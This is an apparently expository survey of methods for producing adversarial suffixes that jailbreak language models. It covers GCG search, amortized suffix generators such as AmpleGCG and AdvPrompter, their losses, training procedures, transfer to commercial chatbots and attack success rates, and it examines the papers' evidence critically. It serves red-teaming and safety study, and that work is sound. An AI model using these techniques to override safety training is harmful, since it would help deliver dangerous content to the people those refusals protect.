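# Language models trained to generate adversarial suffixes in one pass

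## Adversarial suffixes, the search for them, and what it means to amortize it

An adversarial suffix is text that a user appends to a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. In 2023 researchers published a search procedure that finds such suffixes automatically. In its basic form, the procedure starts over for each request and takes minutes to hours. Since 2024 other researchers have trained language models, here called suffix generators, on the suffixes that such searches find. A suffix generator writes new suffixes in seconds by ordinary text generation, without searching.

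The refusals that a suffix overcomes come from safety training. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from a vast body of internet text, and it learns to reproduce the abusive, fraudulent and dangerous parts along with the rest. Developers then train the model on human preferences between replies, which makes helpful and harmless replies more probable and makes the model decline requests for, say, help with a crime. The model still keeps much of what it learned in the first stage. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes safety training as a repair after the fact to a model that can already produce harmful content. The training lowers the probability of that content in reply to a plain request, and an attacker looks for an input that raises it again.

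Chatbot software inserts the user's message into a template, usually after the developer's system prompt and before a marker where the model's reply begins. An outside user controls only the message. The suffix attack leaves the request unchanged and adds tokens after it, within the user's message. Suffixes from the 2023 search look like gibberish, while some later methods produce suffixes that read as ordinary English.

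### Greedy coordinate gradient

The 2023 procedure goes by the name greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Like any optimization method it needs a number to push down. Write $x$ for the request, $q$ for the suffix and $y$ for the opening of a compliant reply, which consists of an assent followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues took as their loss the negative log-probability of that opening:

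$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\log p(y \mid x,q) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the target model, the model under attack, assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin its reply by agreeing.

The loss targets the opening of the reply rather than the harmful content because a request has many acceptable answers. A loss built on one answer would penalize all the others and tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, since a suffix could make a cheerful first word very likely by cancelling the request and asking for a joke instead. The target opening therefore restates the request. The method assumes that a reply that opens by agreeing will probably go on to comply, since each token depends on the tokens before it. This is often true, but the loss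 does not guarantee it.

Finding a suffix with a low loss is hard because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of twenty tokens. Even changing a single token of one suffix allows 640,000 variants, each of which would need its own run of the model. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to reduce the number of variants it tests. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would lower the loss. This estimate can be badly off because it is a linear approximation and swapping a token is a discrete change, so GCG uses it only to shortlist tokens for each position. It then takes a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each altered suffix to get the exact loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, and starts the next round from there.

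None of these ingredients was new. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, differs from GCG mainly in that it picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there, whereas GCG considers swaps at all positions in every round. With the same number of trial runs per round, this change raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 25% to 88% when the task was to make Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, print an exact harmful string. GCG also searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. Counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success, it succeeded on 99 requests against Vicuna-7B and 56 against Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had put through heavier safety training.

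### One request, many requests, and a learned map

The suffix in that last experiment was found for one request. Zou and colleagues also searched for a universal suffix, a fixed string that works on many requests. The procedure is almost the same, except that GCG adds up the gradients and losses over a set of training requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using the whole set from the start. The sum can also include several models, provided they split text into tokens the same way.

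A generator is neither of these strings. It is a function: a request goes in and a suffix made for that request comes out. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, set the three objects side by side as optimization problems. For one request with its target opening, the per-prompt search looks for

$$q^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{q} \; \mathcal{L}(x,q,y).$$

For a set $D$ of requests with their openings, the universal search looks for one string:

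$$\min_{q} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(x,q,y).$$

Training a generator $q_\theta$ means looking for the parameters $\theta$ of a model:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}\big(x,\,q_\theta(x),\,y\big).$$

Paulus and colleagues add a loss term that rewards readable suffixes, but this does not affect the comparison. The generator is a language model that samples its output, so it can produce hundreds of different suffixes for the same request.

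If each method could minimize its loss exactly, per-prompt search would do best, followed by the generator and then the universal suffix. No generator can beat a perfect per-prompt search, because the search can choose the best string for each request. A universal suffix is a generator that ignores its input, so a generator flexible enough to do the same can reach a total loss at least as low as the best universal suffix.

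Nobody can minimize the loss exactly, and the order does not hold in the data. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, one universal suffix that GCG had optimized on 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 unseen requests, compared with 56% for suffixes searched one request at a time. The test sets differed, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Each search probably stops at a mediocre suffix, and searching over many requests at once helps avoid strings that lower the loss on one request without making the model comply. A generator can therefore beat per-prompt GCG without matching the best possible suffix.

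A universal suffix cannot adapt to the wording or subject of a request, and a developer who learns of it can block that one string, as Liao and Sun (2024) point out in *AmpleGCG*. Both limitations are among the reasons for training a generator.

### Amortized optimization

Amortized optimization, the general idea behind such a generator, is older than attacks on language models. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) collects its uses in statistics, control and reinforcement learning under one definition. A family of optimization problems shares an objective but differs in a context, and there is a probability distribution over the contexts. A conventional solver treats each context as a new problem, whereas an amortized method trains a model to predict the solution from the context, which spreads the computation over all the problems the model is given. For suffixes, the context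 is the request, the objective is the adversarial loss and the solution is the suffix.

Amortization can save a lot of time. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. But training can take longer than solving the original problems one by one, in which case amortization saves time overall only if the network is then used on many more problems.

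Amos divides the ways of training such a model into two. In regression-based amortization, somebody first solves many of the problems by conventional means, and the model learns to reproduce the solutions. When the solutions are numbers, the usual measure of error is squared distance. For text the natural choice is the probability that the model gives to the known solution:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_\theta\big(q^\star(x)\mid x\big)\big]$$

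In objective-based amortization there are no known solutions to copy. The model proposes one, the objective scores it, and training adjusts the model so that its proposals score better:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(x,\,q_\theta(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

Each approach has weaknesses that matter for suffixes. Regression needs a set of solved cases, and producing them with GCG takes a lot of compute. Regression also minimizes distance to a known solution rather than the objective itself. Two predictions can be equally far from that solution while one has a much higher loss, and a suffix with one wrong token may fail completely. When a problem has many solutions, a model trained on squared distance would tend to average them, and the average of two good solutions may not be good. Suffixes are an extreme case, since thousands can work for a single request. A language model avoids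 this averaging because it learns a probability distribution over strings, which can assign probability to many different answers.

Objective-based training easily handles problems with multiple solutions and doesn't require a set of known solutions, but its standard form needs a gradient from the loss back through the proposed solution to the model's parameters. Amos works with solutions that are vectors of real numbers, where such a gradient exists. A suffix is a sequence of discrete tokens, and the gradient can't pass through the generator's choice of each token.

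The published generators reflect this difficulty. AmpleGCG, by Liao and Sun, is plain regression. It runs GCG first, then trains a language model on the suffixes that worked. AdvPrompter sets out to solve the objective-based problem, and Paulus and colleagues call it objective-based, but each of its training steps is regression. Because of the broken gradient, it alternates between searching for better suffixes and fitting the generator to those it found, so the targets improve as the generator does.

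Amortized methods are faster than search, but their solutions may be worse. Amos writes that they typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this loss of quality, which they called the amortization gap. A variational autoencoder is a model that compresses data such as images into a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. One network predicts the compressed description of every image, and Cremer and colleagues compared its predictions with descriptions they optimized separately for each image. On handwritten digits, the predictions fell short by 1.34 nats (a unit of log-probability), about half of the model's total error from inferring the descriptions. On a set of small colour photographs, they fell short by 37.47 nats, about 70% of the total. A larger network narrowed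 the gap on the two simpler image sets but did not close it.

The corresponding quantity for a suffix generator is $\mathcal{L}(x,q_\theta(x),y) - \mathcal{L}(x,q^\star(x),y)$. Its size can't be inferred from the figures for images, and nobody can compute it exactly, because the best suffix $q^\star(x)$ is unknown. Researchers can instead compute the difference between a generator and GCG, which can favour the generator. Amos allows that where a search does poorly on single problems, a model that has learned from many of them may do better.

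Amortized models do best on a narrow, well-defined family of problems and may fail on problems unlike the ones in training. A bad prediction does less harm when it is easy to detect, because the user can then fall back on the slow solver. An attacker can detect a failed suffix with one query, by submitting it and reading the reply.

### Access to the target model

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss, which GCG requires. With gray-box access, the attacker gets the probabilities the model assigns to output tokens but no gradients. These probabilities are enough to compute the loss of a given suffix, and AdvPrompter's training requires only this level of access. With black-box access, the attacker can only send text and read the model's replies, as with most commercial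 chatbots.

Attackers reach black-box models through transfer. They find suffixes using a source model whose parameters are public, then try them on a target that was not used in the search. Zou and colleagues optimized one universal suffix on open Vicuna and Guanaco models and submitted it with 388 requests to commercial chatbots of 2023. It succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 29.1% with GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the requests alone. With Claude 2 it succeeded on 1.8%. As the search continued, the loss on the source models kept falling, but success on the black-box models rose and then began to decline, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

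### Measures and test sets

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack succeeds. ASR@k is the share on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it is never lower than ASR and is often much higher. When Zou and colleagues tried four suffixes per request and counted any success, the rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% to 86.6%. More attempts take almost no extra compute for a generator, so papers often report its results as ASR@k with a large k. Such a figure isn't directly comparable to the ASR of a single suffix found by search.

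Both measures depend on a judge, the rule, classifier or person that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The simplest judge is a list of phrases. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of about thirty expressions, among them "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule wrongly counts a rambling reply that never mentions the request as a success, and a fully compliant reply that notes the act is illegal as a refusal.

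On balance, the phrase list's errors seem to inflate the attacker's success rate. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and scored the replies in two ways. The ASR was 93.3% by the phrase list, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether each reply was actually harmful. Under the same GPT-4o judge, GCG succeeded on only 4.0% of requests against GPT-OSS-20B, a newer and much larger open model. Tan and colleagues kept their searches short to save computing time, so a longer search might do better than 4%, but the result is a reason not to assume that success rates from the small models of 2023 apply to newer, larger ones.

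Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a suffix of $|q|$ tokens following a request it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q\mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t=1}^{|q|}\log p(q_t\mid x,q_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p$ now comes from whichever model does the measuring. A perplexity of 10 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely ones. Paulus and colleagues measured about 91,000 for a universal GCG suffix against Vicuna-7B, and 12 for AdvPrompter's suffixes against the same model. Their measuring model, Llama-2-7B, has a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens, so it found the GCG suffix less likely than a string of tokens drawn blindly. A filter that rejects inputs of high perplexity therefore catches plain GCG suffixes with ease.

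Most experiments on generators take their requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their study of GCG. It contains harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation, and a separate set of harmful strings. Zou and colleagues report 500 instructions, but Paulus and colleagues use 520, as do Liao and Sun. Researchers usually train a generator on part of this list and test it on a held-out part, so the test requests resemble the training requests in subject and phrasing.

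MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that Huang and colleagues published in 2023, is a harder test. Liao and Sun use it because it covers other categories of harm and phrases its requests as questions, while AdvBench uses commands. An amortized model is most likely to fail on requests unlike those it was trained on, so a high score on MaliciousInstruct is stronger evidence of a general attack than the same score on the held-out part of AdvBench.

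## Generators trained on the record of a finished search

In one search, GCG tests many thousands of suffixes but returns only the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun found that this discards many suffixes that work, so they kept the full record of each search and trained AmpleGCG on the suffixes that succeeded.

### Why a suffix with a low loss can fail

For one AdvBench request, Liao and Sun plotted the loss of the suffixes that GCG tried against Llama-2-7B-Chat and marked the ones that worked. Suffixes with a lower loss worked more often, which is the assumption behind GCG. But some with a very low loss failed, and at every step of the search GCG passed over many suffixes that had a higher loss but worked.

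To see why some suffixes failed despite a low loss, they fed the model the target opening one token at a time, regardless of what it would have written itself. They recorded how high the model ranked the correct next token at each position. From the second token on, the correct token ranked at or near the top. The first token, which expressed agreement, ranked much lower, and the model tended to start with a refusal word such as "Sorry" instead.

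The loss can be low even when one token is unlikely, because it is summed over the whole opening. In a made-up example with a 20-token opening, the model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each later token 99% under suffix A. Under suffix B, it gives every token 75%.

$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\ln 0.01 - 19 \ln 0.99 \approx 4.8 \qquad \mathcal{L}_B = -20 \ln 0.75 \approx 5.8$$

GCG ranks A above B because A makes the exact opening more likely (0.8% against 0.3%). But an attacker does not need the exact opening, because a reply that begins with the word of assent and later departs from the expected wording may still comply. The model begins with that word 75% of the time under B and 1% of the time under A.

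The later tokens of the opening are also easy to predict. The loss scores each one as if the model had already written the tokens before it, including the agreement to help, and most of them only restate the request in the prompt. When the model writes its own reply, it continues from its own first word, so if that word begins a refusal, the good scores on later tokens no longer matter. Liao and Sun connect this with exposure bias, a known problem in text generation. Developers train and score models on correct preceding text, but in use a model has to continue from whatever it has written so far.

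A separate experiment supports the first half of this account, that the suffix with the lowest loss is not always the most successful. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran GCG for 500 steps, took 50 suffixes at every 25th step and measured the success rate of each. Neither the most successful suffix of the whole run nor the most successful one at the last step had the lowest loss. The last-step result held under two judges, a list of refusal phrases and a trained classifier. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the mismatch to the first few tokens, but only as a hypothesis. The evidence for that cause is the ranking experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

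*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's replies to harmful prompts it refused with its replies to rewritten versions it complied with. In about 10% of these pairs, both replies begin with the same word. The first word therefore usually shows whether the model will refuse or comply, but in a minority of cases this becomes clear only later in the reply.

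Liao and Sun tried the natural remedy of giving the first tokens more weight in the loss, but found that many of the failures remained. Their cruder solution was to test every candidate on the target model instead of relying on the loss for the final choice. Zhou and colleagues did build such a weighting into their own attack, along with a second term that penalizes refusal phrases.

### Keeping every candidate

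Liao and Sun modified GCG to store every suffix it samples and left the rest of the search unchanged. They call the modified search augmented GCG and the storing of suffixes overgeneration. They ran it on 30 random AdvBench requests and counted a request as broken if any stored suffix worked. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the suffix with the lowest loss broke 6 requests (an ASR of 20%), while the full set broke 23 (about 77%). Against Vicuna-7B, the ASR rose from 93% to 100%.

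These figures are more useful for judging how well the loss selects suffixes than for comparing two attacks, because one side gets a single attempt per request and the other gets around 192,000. Both figures come from the same searches, so a perfect selector would have broken 23 requests, while selecting by loss broke 6. On the requests that could be broken, about 12,000 stored suffixes worked on average, roughly 6% of the total, so a random pick from each record would have broken one or two of the 23. Selecting by loss is therefore about four times better than chance, but it still misses 17 of the requests for which the search had found a working suffix.

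The starting figure of 20% is low compared with the 56% that Zou and colleagues had reported against the same model for suffixes searched one request at a time. With 30 requests, a rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two teams used different requests and search settings, and Liao and Sun judged more strictly, counting a reply as harmful only if both a phrase list and Beaver-Cost, a classifier that scores harmfulness, did so. The size of the jump from 20% to 77% is specific to this setup, and overgeneration would have had less room to improve a stronger baseline.

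Overgeneration also helped the universal search. Liao and Sun optimized one suffix on 25 other requests and, to save memory, stored only the best candidate from each step. On the same 30 test requests, the final suffix broke 23% and the stored set 83%. Averaging may do more harm here because a universal search averages over requests as well as tokens. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breadth Beats Depth* that such an average favours requests that are easy to break, and that GCG and its variants overlook promising suffixes because they keep improving a single one. They instead run several short searches and continue the best of them, and they report that this raises success rates and saves time.

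### From the record to a generator

To collect training data, Liao and Sun ran the augmented search on 445 of the 520 AdvBench requests, one at a time, and discarded every suffix whose reply failed either of the two judges. For 318 requests, they had suffixes that worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and others that worked on Vicuna-7B, and they used these requests to train the generators for both models. For the other 127, no suffix had worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of these requests are used in a test described below.

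The successful suffixes for one request are very repetitive, since all candidates from one step of GCG differ from a common parent by a single token. A random sample could therefore consist largely of near copies. To avoid this, Liao and Sun sorted the successes by loss, divided the range into bands, and drew from the bands in turn, taking at most 200 suffixes per request. Suffixes with different losses tend to come from different stages of the search and so have less in common. On the validation requests, however, this scheme did only about as well as random sampling or sampling by step.

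The procedure produced 63,600 pairs of request and suffix for Vicuna-7B, 200 for each of the 318 requests. It produced 58,111 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because some requests had fewer than 200 successful suffixes. Requiring each suffix to work on both models left only 186 requests and 17,950 pairs.

The generator starts as Llama-2-7B, the pretrained model from which Meta made Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning teaches it to continue a request with one of the recorded suffixes. With $D$ for the training requests and $S(x)$ for the suffixes sampled for request $x$, the aim is

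$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{q\in S(x)} \log p_\theta(q\mid x).$$

This objective is the regression-based amortization of the previous section, with up to 200 correct answers per problem instead of one. Neither the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}$ nor the target model appears in it. The generator learns about the target only from the suffixes that passed the filter, so it has no examples of failure. A generator that minimized the sum perfectly would put all its probability on the recorded suffixes for each training request. Its usefulness depends on what it writes for requests that are not in $D$.

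The filter matters more here than a judge usually does, because its mistakes become training examples. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, found that Beaver-Cost often passed replies that neither refused nor contained anything harmful. In one example, the target model mistakes the suffix for code and explains it. Training on such cases teaches a generator to push the target model off topic, which is easier than making it comply. A stricter classifier rejected about a quarter of the supposed successes in the full record. Some of the successes behind the 77% figure are probably harmless replies too.

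### The result on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Liao and Sun tested the generator on 100 AdvBench requests that were not among the 318. It succeeded on 83% of them with 50 suffixes per request, 93% with 100, and 99% with 200. On Vicuna-7B it reached 99% with 50 suffixes, but plain GCG already reached 96% with one suffix per request, leaving little room for improvement. These 2024 results are for models from 2023, which their developers have since replaced.

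In the same test, GCG's own per-prompt suffixes broke 1% of the requests, and the full set of candidates from the per-prompt search broke 16%. These figures exaggerate the generator's advantage because the test set was biased against the search. Liao and Sun had drawn 56 of the 100 requests from the 127 on which this same search had failed, so it could succeed only on the other 44. It broke 16 of those, or 36%, about half the share it had broken when they collected the training data. The reason for this drop is unclear.

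Universal suffixes give a fairer comparison. The best single suffix succeeded on 39% of the 100 test requests. A set of 257 suffixes, all saved from one universal search on 25 requests, succeeded on 94%. The generator reached 99% with 257 attempts per request and 93% with 100 attempts. Most of the improvement from 39% to 99% therefore comes from trying many suffixes instead of one, which doesn't require a generator. The generator succeeded on five more requests than the saved set, and with only 100 requests the confidence intervals for 94% and 99% overlap.

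The generator's lead was larger on MaliciousInstruct, the harder test set. The 257 universal suffixes succeeded on 80% of its requests, while the generator succeeded on 90% with 100 suffixes and 99% with 200. This is the paper's best evidence that training on many requests gives a generator an advantage over a handful of universal searches.

### The 56 requests that per-prompt search never broke

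The hard part of the test set was 56 requests on which the per-prompt search had failed after trying around 192,000 suffixes for each. The generator broke 54 of them with 100 suffixes each and all 56 with 1,000 each. Liao and Sun conclude that it had learned the mapping from requests to suffixes well enough to extend it to requests on which the search that supplied its training data had failed.

The evidence that the 56 requests are "hard" is weak, because Liao and Sun chose them after one random search failed on them. Another run from a different starting point might have succeeded on some, but the paper reports no repeat run. With 100 suffixes, the generator succeeded on 96% of these requests and 89% of the other 44, so whatever stopped the per-prompt search did not make them harder for the generator.

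The difficulty of these requests did not carry over to universal suffixes either. The set of 257 broke 45 of the 56 hard requests, or 80%, although the search that produced the set had not used them. The true number may be higher, because 11 failures would limit the set to 89 of all 100 requests, and Liao and Sun report 94. If the 94 is correct, the universal suffixes broke at least 50 of the 56, compared with 54 for the generator, which made fewer attempts.

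A simpler explanation fits these numbers. A search for a single request easily gets stuck, then uses its remaining steps to try slight variations of a suffix that doesn't work. Many suffixes found for other requests would work on the same request. A generator trained on successes from 318 requests produces a variety of such suffixes without needing to understand the new request.

Liao and Sun checked whether the generator's suffixes appeared among the 192,000 candidates and found no overlap. But those candidates come from the search on the test requests, so a generator that copied suffixes word for word from its training data would also pass this check. The missing control is to append suffixes drawn at random from the training data to the test requests and count how many requests succeed with the same number of attempts.

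Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) ran this control in *SALSA* on their own generator, a variational autoencoder (see the previous section) trained on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had found against three small open models. The generator never sees the request, so it draws suffixes from the same learned distribution every time. Against GPT-4o, with 100 attempts per request, randomly reused training suffixes succeeded on 32% of 100 AdvBench requests, and newly generated suffixes succeeded on 45%.

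Rajput and Subramanyam take the 13-point gain as proof that the generator does more than store its training set, since a generator that had merely memorized it "could at best match direct sampling". But a model that only repeated stored suffixes would also beat the control if it repeated the better ones more often, because the control drew every stored suffix with equal probability, including unfinished ones from the middle of searches. The confidence intervals, 24% to 42% and 36% to 55%, also overlap. The gain over plain reuse is probably real, but reuse accounts for most of the result.

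The same generator bears on the claim that AmpleGCG learned a mapping. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, Rajput and Subramanyam compared their generator, which ignores the request, with AmpleGCG-Plus, Kumar and colleagues' improved generator, which reads it. With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG-Plus broke 99% of requests and their generator broke 96%, or 98.6% on average over five repeats. Ignoring the request therefore makes almost no difference when success rates are near 100%. A single suffix from their generator broke only 5% of requests, so its high score depends on the number of attempts.

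AmpleGCG generalizes in the limited sense that it writes suffixes that work on requests absent from its training data. The hard-request test cannot show that these suffixes work because the generator fitted them to the request, since better sampling alone would produce the same scores.

### Pretraining, more data and a stricter filter

To test which parts of the training procedure matter, Kumar and colleagues varied the generator's starting point (pretrained Llama-2-7B or random parameters for the same network), its training data (the sample of 58,111 pairs or every success in the record), and the classifier that filters the record. The stricter classifier comes from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on language models. They again attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 suffixes per request and used Beaver-Cost as the judge.

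| Start | Training pairs | Filter | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 58,111 | Beaver-Cost | 78% |
| Random parameters | 6,636,586 | Beaver-Cost | 74% |
| Pretrained | 58,111 | Beaver-Cost | 93% |
| Pretrained | 6,636,586 | Beaver-Cost | 96% |
| Pretrained | 5,050,116 | HarmBench | 99% |

Pretraining makes the largest difference, 15 points with the sample and 22 with all the data. The other differences are small for the validation set Kumar and colleagues describe, which has 50 requests, so 3 points is one and a half requests. A single run on that set cannot produce 93% or 99%, so those figures must be averages over several runs or come from a different set of requests. Either way, the table is weak evidence that a hundred times more data helps a pretrained generator.

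The case for the stricter filter is somewhat better than the 3-point gain suggests. The filter was meant to remove Beaver-Cost's errors, but Beaver-Cost is also the judge, and it still counts empty replies as successes. When Kumar and colleagues required both classifiers to agree, the original AmpleGCG scored 81% on the 100 test requests with 100 suffixes, and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 90%. AmpleGCG-Plus changed both the amount of data and the filter, so this comparison does not show which helped. But the result makes it unlikely that the improvement consists of replies that only Beaver-Cost would count.

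The benefit of pretraining is surprising at first, because a pretrained model has learned to write fluent text and here has to write strings that no person would. One might have expected it to have more to unlearn. Kumar and colleagues cite Kallini and colleagues (2024), who studied whether language models can learn artificial "impossible" languages and whose results suggest that the usual architecture is poorly suited to unnatural languages.

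The paper hypothesizes that pretraining helps a model sort its inputs into groups. A generator that recognizes a request as, say, a kind of fraud could then match it with the kind of suffix that worked on similar requests. The ablation does not test this hypothesis against other explanations.

A rival explanation is that pretraining helps by teaching a model which pieces of a suffix tend to occur together, but this is probably not the main reason. Although suffixes make no sense as sentences, they consist of word fragments, program code, markup and punctuation, all of which are common in internet text. A generator that starts with random parameters has to learn these patterns from the suffixes alone. If that were its main obstacle, more suffixes should help, yet it did no better with 6.6 million pairs than with 58,111.

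Both sets cover the same 318 requests, which suggests that the difficulty lay in understanding the requests. The generator that started untrained saw only 318 short English texts in training, however many suffixes came with them, so it had little chance to learn that two differently worded requests have similar meanings. The pretrained model could already understand new requests. This explanation agrees with the part of Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis that concerns reading requests, but it does not require each type of request to have its own type of suffix.

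In this experiment, the pretrained generator and the target both descend from Llama-2-7B, so the generator's initial parameters may also reflect how the target responds to odd strings. A pretrained model from another family, trained on the same pairs, would show how much this shared origin contributes, but the ablation does not include one.

Although it was trained on only 318 short texts, the generator without language pretraining broke about three quarters of the requests with 100 suffixes each. It can extract very little meaning from a new request, though it may pick up on phrases that recur across AdvBench. Rajput and Subramanyam's generator also had no language pretraining, apart from token representations borrowed from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it reached 96% on a related target without taking the request as input. The two experiments differ in target, judge and training suffixes, so the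 figures are not directly comparable. Both results would make sense if pretraining mainly keeps unfamiliar requests from disrupting the generator's output, since a generator that ignores the request doesn't have this problem.

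## Generators trained in alternation with a search

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvPrompter by letting the generator guide the search for its own training examples, so each search should start from a better generator than the last one did. AmpleGCG's training data, by contrast, came from a search that ended before the generator existed, so nothing the generator learned could improve the data.

### A loss with a readability term

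AdvPrompter modifies GCG's loss by weighting each token of the target opening and adding a penalty for unnatural text.

$$\mathcal{L}(x,q,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{1}{t}\,\log p_{\text{target}}(y_t \mid x,q,y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p_{\text{base}}(q_t \mid x,q_{<t})$$

The factor $1/t$ gives the first token of the opening full weight, the second half and the tenth a tenth. This addresses the problem of low-loss suffixes that still lead to a refusal. In the previous section's made-up example, suffix A had a lower plain loss than suffix B, although A had a 1% chance of agreement and B had 75%. With the weights, B has the lower loss, at about 1.0 compared with about 4.6 for A. Liao and Sun found that many failures remained after they put extra weight on the first tokens, so the weighting probably reduces the problem without removing it.

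The penalty measures how improbable the suffix is under a base model, Llama-2-7B before any safety training. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the search trades for fluency. The generator starts as a copy of the same base model, so its suffixes are fluent from the start, whether or not they work.

Training the generator means minimizing the sum of this loss over the training requests, with $q_\theta(x)$ in place of $q$. Ordinary gradient descent fails here because the suffix is made of discrete tokens. For a given random draw, a small change in $\theta$ either leaves a token the same or replaces it with another. The loss therefore stays flat and then jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The average loss over many draws does change smoothly, and reinforcement learning estimates its slope from samples. Paulus and colleagues also tried this, with poor results described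 below.

They also point to a difficulty that would remain even if text were continuous. Each token of a suffix depends on the ones before it, so a parameter change meant to improve the fifth token also alters the first four, which changes the text the fifth has to continue. They compare this to moving a robot arm into a given pose. If all joints adjust at once, each has to react to the movements of the joints before it, but the task becomes trivial if each joint is given its correct angle. Fitting a model to a known suffix resembles the easy version, because training conditions each token on the correct preceding tokens instead of on whatever the generator would have written.

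### Search, fit and repeat

To get from the original problem to the easy version, Paulus and colleagues treat the suffix as a free variable and require it to equal the generator's output. They then relax this requirement into a penalty with weight $\mu$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \min_{q} \Big[\, \mathcal{L}(x,q,y) - \mu \log p_\theta(q \mid x) \Big]$$

The penalty is small when the generator would be likely to write $q$. With $\theta$ held fixed, what remains is a search for a suffix that has a low loss and is not too foreign to the generator. With the suffixes held fixed, $\mathcal{L}$ drops out because it does not contain $\theta$, and the generator's task is

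$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta\big(q(x,y) \mid x\big),$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the suffix that the search found. This is the same regression that trains AmpleGCG, except that the suffixes to copy change as training goes on.

The search writes a suffix one token at a time. At each position it samples candidate tokens from the generator's predictions, appends each candidate to the suffix so far, and computes the loss on the target model. It favours the candidates with the lowest loss and keeps several partial suffixes, because always taking the best token often led to a poor suffix. The search does not have to compute the penalty with weight $\mu$, since every candidate comes from the generator.

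Because the search chooses a token at every position, it can find suffixes that the generator would rarely sample on its own. Suppose the generator gives the best candidate at each of 20 positions a 10% chance. The search can assemble that suffix in one pass, while plain sampling would produce it on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. The fitting step then makes the generator more likely to produce such suffixes, and the next search starts from the updated generator.

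The generator's proposals replace GCG's gradient shortlist, so the attacker needs only the probabilities that the target assigns to the tokens of the opening. Paulus and colleagues compare their search with AutoDAN, a gradient-guided search for readable suffixes that Zhu and colleagues published in 2023. AutoDAN tests about forty times as many candidates per token. With an untrained generator, the new search finds worse suffixes than AutoDAN, but later in training it matches AutoDAN and sometimes does better. This improvement is the paper's most direct evidence that the two steps help each other, because the search procedure stays the same and the gain must come from the generator's proposals.

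The suffixes go into a replay buffer, a store of limited size that prioritizes suffixes that made the target comply and have a low loss. The fitting step draws its examples from the buffer instead of only the latest search results. Searches take a lot of compute, and the buffer lets training reuse their results. It also keeps older successes in the training data after the generator has moved on to other wordings.

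Replay buffers come from reinforcement learning, and Paulus and colleagues also describe their method in its terms. The generator is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. The search collects sequences that do better than the policy's own, and the fitting step trains the policy to imitate them. An ordinary reinforcement learner would instead generate its own suffixes and receive a reward for each.

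### Strong results on weak targets, and a cold start on Llama-2

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter on 104 held-out AdvBench requests, using a phrase list to judge the responses. They compared it with universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, and gave every method ten attempts per request. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method (test ASR@10) | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
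|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 87.5% | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| AdvPrompter, warm start | 85.6% | 95.9% | 46.1% |
| Universal GCG | 82.7% | 99.0% | 2.1% |
| Universal AutoDAN | 84.9% | 86.5% | 2.1% |

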